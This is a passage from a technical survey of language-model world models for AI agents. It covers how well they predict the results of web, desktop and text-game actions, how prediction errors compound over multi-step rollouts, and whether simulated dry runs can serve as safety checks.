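Before building WMA, Chae and colleagues tested whether language models could already predict the results of their actions. For each of 100 steps from WebArena, they showed a model the current page and the action, then asked it to choose between the real next page and a similarly worded page from the same session. Four leading models of 2024 chose correctly 54.75 percent of the time on average. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost no better than that.

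In a second test, the models had to choose the correct action from ten options, and on average they succeeded 49 percent of the time. GPT-4o improved from 53 to 73 percent when it also received the real page that each action led to. Knowing the results therefore helped these models a lot, but they could not reliably predict them on their own.

GPT-4o predicted poorly in Chae and colleagues' test but worked well as WebDreamer's world model, probably because the two tasks need different levels of detail. Chae and colleagues' test required models to tell apart two pages with much the same wording. In the disk example, it is enough to predict that "Office Products" leads to printers and "Electronics" leads to computers.

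*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) makes telling outcomes apart the goal of training. A prediction helps a ranker only if it shows how one action's result differs from another's. If the world model writes "the page will update with relevant options" for all five candidates, the ranker has no basis for choosing between them, even though every prediction may be true. A full copy of the next page gives the ranker too much text, and the one important difference may be hard to find among thousands of unchanged words.

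Training for this goal requires knowing what several different actions would do from the same page, while ordinary recordings show only one. The researchers found pages that appeared in more than one recording and merged them, which gave them 7,730 pages with several known continuations. The world model describes the result of one action. A judge model then sees only this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action. If $\hat{z}$ is the description, $s$ the right page, $s'$ the wrong one and $J$ the judge's choice, the main reward is

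$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } J(\hat{z}, s, s') = s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The world model's description of a page can take any form that lets the judge recognize the page. On pages held back from training, the judge picked the right one 80.8 percent of the time with these descriptions, 74.5 percent with those from Gu and colleagues' trained 7B model, and 49.4 percent with GPT-4o's, which is no better than guessing. A model trained on the same data to write out the full page reached only 47.8 percent, so the difference came from the training goal.

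The team then measured whether the descriptions improved ranking. In WebPRMBench, a set of web decisions with one preferred action and four rejected ones, a ranker has to place the preferred action first. The ranker was Qwen2.5-7B, either as released or after training on examples of preferred actions. WebWorld-8B, the comparison model, writes out the full next page:

| Information given to the ranker | Ranker as released (%) | Trained ranker (%) |
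|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 42.8 | 55.8 |
| Actions and WebWorld-8B's predictions | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| Actions and discriminative predictions | 54.7 | 72.7 |

Both kinds of prediction helped. But WebArbiter-7B, another ranker in the comparison, reached 74.6 percent without any predictions. It was trained to reason in writing about the candidates before choosing. A ranker that reasons about consequences itself may have less need for a separate world model. The researchers did not test whether their predictions would also improve WebArbiter.

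They tested a complete agent on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, with GPT-4o proposing and choosing the actions. It completed 13.9 percent of tasks when it took its first idea, 21.8 percent when it ranked five candidates, and 28.5 percent when it ranked five candidates with their predicted results. Ranking alone accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, compared with about a fifth in WebDreamer's shopping test. How much the predictions add depends on the tasks and the set-up.

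Gains on desktop software have been smaller. Guan and colleagues used their model of Word, Excel and PowerPoint to compare candidate actions. In one of their examples, the task is to protect an Excel workbook with a password. The model predicts the screen that would follow each of several clicks, and only the one after "Protect Workbook" leads towards the goal. Across all tasks, the agents' scores changed as follows:

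| Agent | No prediction (%) | Predicted text (%) | Predicted screenshot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 |

Predicted text raised three agents' scores by one to two points and slightly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's. Predicted screenshots raised all four agents' scores by half a point to three points. Guan and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to avoiding loops. An agent sometimes keeps choosing an action that returns it to the same screen, and a preview shows this result before the agent acts. They also found that knowing a menu had opened mattered more than having an accurate picture of its icons.

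### When the agent decides whether to look ahead

In all these systems, a program calls the world model at fixed points. Developers could instead offer the world model as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that take both images and text. The tasks were crossing a grid without falling in, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

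The "world model" in these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct, and prediction errors cannot explain any failure. The tasks were visual and the predictions were not text, so the results are only indirect evidence about textual dry runs.

Even so, access to the tool lowered average success for six of the nine models. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 40 to 36 percent and Llama 4 Maverick from 35 to 27 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 20 percent. Only GPT-5-mini (from 41 to 43 percent) and GPT-5 (from 47 to 48 percent) improved. GPT-5 gained more on the grid, rising from 77 to 89 percent.

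How often the models used the tool had little to do with how much it helped them. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of tasks and GPT-5-mini in 61 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its performance fell the most. Performance dropped further when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting. Tasks with more simulations also failed more often, but this may be because agents simulate more when they are stuck on hard tasks.

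Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the failures. Many agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others had already settled on a plan and used the simulation only to confirm it. The researchers recommend that agents propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results. WebDreamer's loop makes agents do this, which may be why they gain from predictions there but not when they have to manage the tool themselves.

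### Do stronger agents still gain?

A simple calculation shows why selection should help strong agents less. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the agent's first proposal is good, $p_k$ the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals is good, and $q$ the probability that the scoring step picks a good one when there is one. Choosing among $k$ proposals beats taking the first only if

$$q \cdot p_k > p_1$$

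Predictions that improve a weak agent's choices could make a strong agent's choices worse. Suppose a weak agent's first idea is good 60 percent of the time, and a set of five ideas includes a good one 90 percent of the time. Choosing among the five is then better than taking the first idea if the scoring step picks a good idea more than 67 percent of the time when there is one. If a strong agent's figures are 95 and 98 percent, the scoring step has to do so more than about 97 percent of the time.

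Some results fit this reasoning. When Shen and colleagues reran WebDreamer with Qwen3-VL-Plus, the agent completed 22.7 percent of VisualWebArena tasks with or without WebDreamer. On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer raised success from 12.7 to 14.7 percent. With GLM-4.5V, another model that reads images and text, it raised success on the classified-ads tasks from 21.4 to 33.9 percent. GLM-4.5V started well behind Qwen3-VL-Plus on these tasks but finished slightly ahead with predictions.

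Weaker models do not always gain more. WMA added about four percentage points for both GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, only the GPT-5 models benefited, and GPT-5 had the highest average success to begin with. Stronger models may be better at using predictions.

The most direct evidence comes from a desktop experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Their agent, which was far more successful than the web agents above, gained almost nothing from seeing real screenshots of each action's result, the best information a world model could provide. In a 2024 test, by contrast, seeing the real next pages raised GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing actions from 53 to 73 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2024 test measured single choices and the desktop experiment measured whole tasks. Still, the newer result suggests that capable agents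 on familiar software either already anticipate the outcomes or fail for reasons that seeing the next screen in advance does not fix.

A separate world model is therefore most likely to help small or weak agents choose better actions, and perhaps stronger ones on unfamiliar software. These benchmarks don't show how useful it is as a safeguard, because they measure completed tasks rather than damage.

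## How often is the next step predicted correctly?

Published figures for one-step accuracy range from zero to almost 100 percent. They depend on the environment, whether the developers trained the model on that environment, and what the researchers counted as correct. In the tests below, a model receives the real history of earlier steps and predicts only the next one, so its own earlier mistakes cannot affect the prediction.

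### GPT-4 in text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They used 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science, and wrote out the complete state of each game as a list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 received this list, an action and, in most runs, the rules of the game, and had to write the next state. This was easier than predicting how a real server will respond, because GPT-4 could see the complete state.

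Wang and colleagues split each step into two parts. If $c$ stands for the rules and other background information, then

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}}_{t+1})$$

$F_{\text{act}}$ gives the direct effect of the action, and $F_{\text{env}}$ gives what the environment then does by itself. For example, an agent turns on a sink, and water then fills the cup standing in it. The researchers also separated steps that changed something from steps that changed nothing. These are GPT-4's best results in any set-up:

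| What GPT-4 had to predict | Steps with a change (%) | Steps without a change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of the action | 77.1 | 90.2 |
| What the environment does by itself | 49.7 | 93.8 |
| Both at once | 59.9 | 73.9 |

Changes of the second kind matter for a dry run because much damage happens after the action, as when a storage service deletes photos a week after a customer switches plans. GPT-4 predicted these changes correctly only half the time with the rules of the game, and at most 24.4 percent of the time without them. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it often left out changes it could predict separately. Many of its other errors involved arithmetic, such as calculating a temperature, or common sense, such as setting the focus of a camera.

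Four of the researchers also did the task on the five games where GPT-4 had predicted the effects of actions worst. They were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4. The choice of games favored the humans, but the result shows that the task was not unreasonably hard. GPT-4 is now long outdated, so these figures don't describe current models.

### What counts as correct?

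Wang and colleagues could check each property separately because their game states had a fixed format. Most environments return free text, which is harder to grade.

Exact match, the strictest measure, counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to the real text, so harmless rewordings count as errors. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which an agent in a text adventure examines a door. The game describes it as "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the world model predicts that the door "looks well-built". The prediction scores zero on exact match, although the difference has no effect on the game.

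Word overlap gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of predicted words that also occur in the real text and $R$ the share of real words that occur in the prediction, the usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This measure has the opposite weakness. *MemWM* (2026) illustrates it with a kitchen where a clean mug is on the countertop and an apple is inside the closed fridge. Counting the shared words in its example sentences gives these scores:

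| Prediction | Correct? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The same facts in other words | Yes | 0.82 |
| The mug is in the fridge and the apple on the countertop | No | 1.00 |
| The mug is dirty | No | 0.95 |
| The fridge is open | No | 0.95 |

The only correct prediction gets the lowest score. The prediction with the swapped objects gets a perfect score because it contains the same words as the actual text in a different order. *MemWM* therefore proposes extracting facts from both texts, such as product numbers, prices and options on a shopping page, and comparing those. This handles rewording well, but it ignores any fact the designers did not think to extract.

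A multiple-choice test avoids grading free text by having the model pick the real next state from a set that includes wrong alternatives. In one such test by Chae and colleagues, four leading models of 2024 did little better than chance. The result depends heavily on how similar the alternatives are. A model may also recognize a state that it could not have described, and in a dry run it must describe the next state because the real one is not available to include as an option.

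The most flexible way to measure accuracy is to have a language model grade the prediction against a rubric. AgentWorldBench, the Qwen Team's benchmark from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses the same five-part rubric as the team's training reward. Three candidate judges differed in strictness but ranked the world models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99). Judges that agree can still make the same mistakes, and Huang and colleagues found that a judge can overlook the one missing item that a decision depends on.

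The rubric also has a gap that matters for safety. The judge requires an exact match only for content that the session determines, such as the text of a file the agent has just written. Predictions about anything that already existed in the environment only have to be plausible, because a world model cannot reliably predict details such as which software version a machine has. This is reasonable, but the state of the off-site backups in the disk example also existed beforehand, so a prediction that wrongly describes them as intact could receive full marks.

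### Prompted and trained models in 2025

*From Word to World* compared prompted models with small models trained on the environment. It covers household chores (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and software tools (StableToolBench). GPT-4o acted as the agent to produce the recordings for the first four. A prediction counted as correct only if it reproduced the reply exactly and also stated correctly whether the task was now complete:

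| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44.5 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 56.9 | 49.0 | 14.1 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
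| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 49.3 |

Training affected accuracy much more than the choice of model did. The scores near 100 percent came from ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the world model also received a description of the starting state that the agent never saw, including what was inside closed cupboards. These scores show that a small model can learn the rules of a household when it is given the contents. In the disk example, the equivalent would be telling the model in advance whether the off-site copies work. Accuracy was lower in the other three environments, where the model received no such description.

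In one wrong prediction, a tool call requested the bank identification codes of Japan, and the world model returned a correctly formatted list with invented banks and codes such as "01234567". The trained Qwen model scored 79.2 on tool calls by word overlap, compared with 48.9 percent by exact match. Part of that difference comes from harmless rewording, but a reply also scores word overlap for correct field names even when the contents are invented.

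Without examples, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o in three of the five environments. The most likely reason is that scoring by exact match penalizes correct predictions that are worded differently. Three examples can teach a model how an environment words its replies, but not much about how a household or laboratory works. Yet they raised GPT-5's score from 35 to 67 percent in ALFWorld, ten points above GPT-4o, and from 9 to 44 percent in TextWorld, where wording varies most. With examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini also beat GPT-4o in ALFWorld, by 63.8 to 56.9 percent, so exact match does not track general ability closely. Still, GPT-5 only matched GPT-4o in SciWorld even with examples, so it may have a real weakness there. Grading the same predictions on their facts rather than their wording would settle the question.

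### How much data does each environment need?

*From Word to World* is the source of the training data figures given earlier, which range from about 20,000 trajectories for text games to more than 160,000 for tool calls. More open environments also needed larger models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the games almost as well as one with 7 billion, but larger models did clearly better on shopping and tool calls. These have far more possible replies, so a model has more to memorize.

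Some of what a model learns carries over to other environments. In *From Word to World*, one model trained on several environments together, with only 1,000 trajectories from each, did better than models trained separately, except on tool calls. When the Qwen Team ran reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, the model's terminal score on AgentWorldBench rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on tool calls. This suggests that the model learned general patterns in how software behaves, such as how errors spread, as well as the format of a terminal.

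### Where things stood in June 2026

AgentWorldBench contains 2,170 single steps from real sessions in which five frontier agents worked on tasks from nine existing benchmarks. The scores run from 0 to 100, but they are average marks from the judge, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 percent of predictions were right:

| Environment | Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
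|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 68 | 70 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| Web search | 38 | 37 | 35 | 29 | 30 |
| Terminal | 58 | 54 | 59 | 58 | 52 |
| Software engineering | 68 | 66 | 64 | 65 | 59 |
| Android | 60 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Websites | 51 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 53 |
| Desktop systems | 68 | 69 | 67 | 70 | 67 |
| Average | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 54.6 |

Web search was the hardest environment for every model, because a search returns facts from pages that keep changing. Factual accuracy was also the lowest of the five scores. For the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, it rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 during reinforcement learning. The model learned formatting much faster, so its predictions can look right before their contents are reliable.

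World-model training raised the larger model's average from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. The larger model's lead over GPT-5.4 is less impressive, at less than half a point. Training on the benchmark's own rubric probably also helped the Qwen Team's model on this test.

A second set of tests supports that suspicion. The team wrote small programs that check a prediction for one specific property. Some test error handling, for instance whether the model predicts an error message when an agent deletes a file that does not exist. Others test long-range consistency, meaning whether the prediction takes account of something the agent changed or saw much earlier in the session. A third group tests whether the model follows instructions about what to simulate. GPT-5.4 came first overall with 72.9 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 67.6 and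 the larger Qwen-AgentWorld with 67.1. The results for three environments show where the models struggled:

| Check | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Qwen-AgentWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors: tool calls | 84.5 | 78.4 | 75.7 |
| Errors: terminal | 88.7 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Errors: software engineering | 65.4 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| Long-range: tool calls | 88.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Long-range: terminal | 53.7 | 56.1 | 51.2 |
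| Long-range: software engineering | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 |

In terminals, the models predicted most errors but got only slightly more than half of the long-range cases right. Dry runs often depend on these long-range cases. For example, if an agent opened a log of failed backups twenty steps ago, the model has to connect that log to the delete command it is testing now. The programs are not fully independent of the judge, because the team kept only cases where the two agreed on sample predictions.

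### Adding notes and lookups

By October 2026, researchers had raised these scores without further training. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Env, a system that first turns old recordings into a "worldbook", a reference file of available actions, facts worth tracking, general rules and examples of real replies. When an agent proposes an action, a language model looks up the relevant entries and predicts both the visible reply and the lasting change to the state. A program checks the predicted change against the worldbook and saves it for later steps.

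Keeping a separate record of the state helps with changes that don't appear on the screen. Deleting `report.txt` usually prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. Trace2Env can record the deletion once, while a model that only rereads the earlier screens has to work it out again each time.

Long and colleagues compared the system with ordinary prompting on four of the seven environments in AgentWorldBench, using two models:

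| Environment | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | GPT-5.6 Sol, Trace2Env | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 55.8 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Software engineering | 65.9 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| Android | 62.8 | 65.1 | 57.3 | 65.5 |
| Websites | 54.2 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 57.9 |

The terminal worldbook came from only 20 recorded sessions, and a version built from 36 scored higher still. Adding general rules alone to a basic worldbook did not help, while adding real examples raised the terminal score by about 2.5 points. For Android and software engineering, Long and colleagues built the worldbooks from other sessions in the same benchmark, which may have made those tests easier. For terminals, websites and software engineering, the improvement also held on tasks absent from the recordings used to build the worldbook.

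In one ALFWorld example, an agent tried to set down a tissue box with a "put" command that the game does not support. Nothing happened, but a prompted model made a typical error and predicted that the box was now in place. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would change. In a dry run, the prompted model's error would make the failed action look successful.

A worldbook still contains only what past sessions revealed. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the world model read files, database entries and logs in the real environment before it predicts, but not change anything. The model can use each result to choose what to read next, for example going from a customer's record to an account, then to a policy, then to an exception in that policy. If the relevant fact lies at the end of $D$ such lookups with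 $K$ possibilities at each, a model that chooses as it goes needs at most $D + 1$ reads, while a system that selects all its reads in advance needs a number that grows with $K^D$. With three lookups and ten possibilities at each, choosing as it goes takes at most four reads, and selecting in advance takes several hundred.

Across three benchmarks, agents that used this method had a task completion rate on average 40 percentage points higher than agents with a prompted world model. Where a comparison with a trained world model was available, the rate was 12 points higher. These figures measure task success, not prediction accuracy. But the method fits the disk example well, since a model with read access could check whether the off-site copies exist before predicting the effect of a deletion.

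### Average accuracy and rare steps

The scores above combine actions that can be undone with actions that cannot. If irreversible actions are rare, a model can have a high average and still predict them badly. The trained Qwen model's 99.87 percent in ALFWorld, for example, is equivalent to 13 errors in 10,000 steps. If ten of those steps were irreversible, the model could be wrong about all ten.

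An average can even favor the worse model for safety. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-written rules and asked what the environment would do by itself, the result depended on the format of the answer:

| Format of the answer | Steps with a change (%) | Steps without a change (%) | Average if one step in ten has a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete next state | 38.6 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
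| Only what changes | 22.2 | 92.3 | 85.3 |

The last column shows the scores calculated for an environment where such changes are rare. Asking only for changes scores 15 points higher there, even though GPT-4 got far fewer of the real changes right that way. Wang and colleagues avoided this distortion by sampling up to ten steps with a change and ten without for each type of action, and reporting the two groups separately.

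Errors may also be more common on the steps that matter. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues cite work in which language models often failed to predict hidden side effects that spread from one part of a company's software to another. A safety benchmark would therefore need a separate group of irreversible actions with known consequences. It would have to count how often the model predicts a loss that does occur and how often it predicts one that does not.

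## How fast do errors build up over several steps?

In the worst case, errors add up almost in proportion to the number of steps. A model that is off by one percentage point at each step can be off by about 26 points on the risk of a 30-step plan. In experiments, most plans that an agent worked out inside a model still succeeded in text games with fixed rules, but many failed on a simulated shopping site.

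A mistake at step 3 of a rollout becomes part of the situation at step 4, which doesn't happen in the one-step tests. If the model wrongly predicts that a backup finished, it will then predict that deleting the original is harmless.

### A bound on the total error

The usual measure of the gap between a predicted distribution $\hat P$ and the true one $P$ is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event $A$:

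$$\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat P) = \max_A |P(A) - \hat P(A)|$$

For example, if an upload really fails 3 percent of the time and the model's figure is 2 percent, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose this distance is at most $e$ at every step, whatever state the plan has reached. To compare a real run of $H$ steps with a simulated one, imagine a series of mixed runs. In run $k$, the real environment produces the first $k$ steps and the model produces the rest. Run 0 is entirely simulated and run $H$ is entirely real. Neighboring runs differ in how a single step comes about, so the probability of any event, such as losing data along the way, differs by at most $e$ between them. Adding up the $H$ differences gives

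$$|P_H(A) - P_0(A)| \le \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} |P_{k+1}(A) - P_k(A)| \le He$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 30$, the bound is 0.30. If the model predicts a 5 percent chance that a plan will lose data, the real chance could be as high as 35 percent. Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point over 30 steps would require $e$ below about 1 in 3,000.

A simpler calculation treats the errors as independent. If each prediction has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, all 30 are right with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, so about 26 percent of rollouts contain at least one error. This is a count of flawed rollouts, while the bound limits the error in a probability, but the two turn out to be closely related. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a share $1 -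 e$ of the overlap, so the total error is at most

$$1 - (1-e)^H$$

For the 30-step plan, this is also 0.26. The simpler bound $He$ is looser because it can count the same lost probability more than once. With $e = 0.05$ over 30 steps, it gives 1.5, which is too large to be a probability, while the sharper bound gives 0.79.

If each step of a data migration has a 1 percent chance of permanently corrupting the archive, a model that always predicts the step will go well is off by only 0.01 each time. Over 30 steps, it predicts no risk at all, but the archive has a 26 percent chance of ending up corrupted. Lobel and Parr used a similar example, with just two states, to prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

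### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a standard version of this result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the total reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) collects in the real environment with the total it collects in the model. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version for a fixed number of steps. It first bounds the difference in reward by the distance between the two distributions of whole runs, then breaks the difference down into errors at each step.

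The classic version has no fixed end. Instead, a discount factor $\gamma$ makes each later step count a little less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, the difference between the real value $V$ and the predicted value $\hat V$ satisfies

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, so $\gamma = 0.9$ corresponds to about ten steps. By step $t$ the model's probabilities can be off by up to $te$, and that error carries into the reward at that step, so the error summed over all steps grows with the square of the horizon. For a dry run, the square applies to harm that continues, such as an outage that costs money every hour, while the linear bound applies to a single event, such as a deletion.

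*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says some systems keep their rollouts below about ten steps because of this quadratic growth. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), closer analysis of the bound cannot remove the problem, so improvements have to come from how developers train the model.

### Why a benchmark average is not enough

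The bound requires the error to be small in every state the plan can reach, but a benchmark reports an average over its own sample of steps. As the 2022 survey notes, the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to measure in practice. The requirement is especially hard to meet in software. If a command has only one possible result and the model makes a single prediction, the distance in that state is either 0 or 1. A model with 99 percent accuracy still has a distance of 1 wherever it is wrong, so no small $e$ holds everywhere.

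A weaker condition is enough. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma using the average error over the states and actions that the policy itself reaches in the model. A benchmark's average error, by contrast, usually comes from other agents working on other tasks.

Average accuracy per step can greatly overstate the chance of a rollout without errors. Suppose a model is always right about 98 of every 100 benchmark steps and right half the time about the other two, which are database changes. Its average accuracy is 99 percent. For a 30-step plan with three database changes, the chance of a rollout without errors is $0.5^3$, or 12.5 percent, rather than the 74 percent calculated from the average ($0.99^{30}$).

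### Replaying simulated plans in reality

A direct way to test rollouts is to let an agent complete a task inside the world model, record its actions, and replay them in the real environment. *From Word to World*, by Li and colleagues, introduced the consistency ratio for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when the agent works in reality}}$$

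They tested seven agents with a trained Qwen2.5-7B world model. The averages were:

| Environment | Success in reality (%) | Success inside the model (%) | Success on replay (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
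| WebShop (online shopping) | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

The first three environments follow fixed rules, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld the model also received the full starting state. A second world model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

These ratios are much higher than one-step accuracy would suggest. The Qwen model reproduced 71 percent of single replies exactly in TextWorld and 79 percent in WebShop. Runs in both average about ten steps, according to Huang and colleagues. If errors were independent, only 3 percent of TextWorld rollouts and 10 percent of WebShop rollouts would be free of mistakes. Most mismatches must therefore have been harmless to the task, such as differences in wording. Some may still affect safety, because the ratio measures only task completion, not side effects.

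WebShop is harder because the model has to invent the products that each search returns. An agent that picks an invented product will probably have nothing to click on when the actions are replayed on the real site. Li and colleagues confirmed that search was the main problem by starting rollouts from real search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, this raised the consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

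The ratio also depends on the agent. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 in ALFWorld but only 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The WebShop figure is imprecise because the agent solved only about 6 percent of those tasks to begin with. Li and colleagues attribute the low ratios to the training data, which came entirely from GPT-4o. A weaker agent takes actions that GPT-4o would rarely take, so the data contains few examples of their results.

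More varied data partly solved this problem. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. With the mixed data, the consistency ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 across the four agents absent from that data, and from 0.49 to 0.81 for one of them, GPT-4o-mini. But the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the mixed data included that agent's trajectories.

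An agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following a malicious instruction, also behaves in ways that are rare in recordings of competent work, so a guardrail's rollouts may be least reliable for the agents that most need checking.

### How a good ratio can hide disagreement

The consistency ratio compares two totals, and the tasks behind them need not be the same. Huang and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-7B world model on 200 WebShop tasks with the small agent Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 tasks in reality and 24 on replay, so the ratio was 0.83. But their figures imply that only 10 tasks were in both groups:

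| | Solved on replay | Failed on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in reality | 10 | 19 |
| Failed in reality | 14 | 157 |

The ratio can exceed 1. With a world model that Huang and colleagues had trained to preserve the agent's decisions, GPT-4o solved 38 tasks in reality and 40 on replay, a ratio of 1.05. The simulated pages had led the agent to take different actions, some of which happened to work where its real attempt had failed. Huang and colleagues do not take such results as evidence that the model improves on reality.

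They therefore prefer the per-task share that they used to test their training reward, called the pairwise consistency ratio. With $R$ for the set of tasks solved in reality and $W$ for the set solved on replay, it is

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{pw}} = \frac{|R \cap W|}{|R|}$$

This ratio cannot exceed 1, and successes on other tasks cannot offset lost ones. The ratio is 0.34 for Qwen3-8B in the example above and 0.84 for GPT-4o. An agent that samples its answers at random can also fail a task it solved earlier, so Huang and colleagues turned random sampling off.

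Neither ratio measures how often a plan succeeds in the world model but fails in the real environment. In TextWorld, Qwen3-32B completed all 200 tasks inside the original world model, but only 98 when its actions were replayed. Without the world model, the agent completed 97 percent of the tasks. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak agent, 85 of 200 tasks succeeded only inside the world model. Training the world model to preserve decisions reduced this number to 19. Huang and colleagues explain that a world model can make a task easier than the real one by leaving out obstacles or generating text that sounds like success. For someone using a rollout to approve a plan, these false successes matter more than a high consistency ratio.

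### Do longer rollouts help an agent choose?

A longer rollout is useful only if its benefits outweigh its extra errors. Gu and colleagues tested this by varying how many steps ahead WebDreamer simulated on the 100 live-website tasks from Online-Mind2Web. It completed 37 percent of tasks when it looked one step ahead and 32 percent when it looked two or three steps ahead, compared with 26 percent without simulation. The five-point drop is only five tasks, but looking further ahead than one step clearly did not help.

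Gu and colleagues traced the drop mainly to the actions the language model generated during the rollout. It tended to propose clicks that would advance the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer them. Every path then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. They also mention the build-up of prediction errors.

The format of the predictions may affect how fast errors build up. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues note that short descriptions of state changes get worse faster than full-page predictions as the number of steps grows. This is probably because the short descriptions do not list the buttons available for the next click.

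### Judging a whole plan

A guardrail may need to check whether a complete plan will work, rather than choose the next action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text games. For each game, they wrote a program that produces a correct sequence of actions. The real game ran any earlier steps, and the language model then simulated the last 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the sequence. A simulation counted as correct only if the model predicted the final score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won.

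Accuracy fell as the simulated share grew, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini widened. But the number of steps predicted difficulty poorly. The models could judge some long plans easily, while a few key steps, often ones that needed scientific knowledge, caused most of the failures. This fits the earlier calculation, in which three difficult steps mattered more than the other 27. A guardrail should therefore weigh a plan's hardest step more heavily than its length.

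Both models also often returned an empty answer. They were prompted only for changes, so an empty answer would read as a prediction that nothing had changed.

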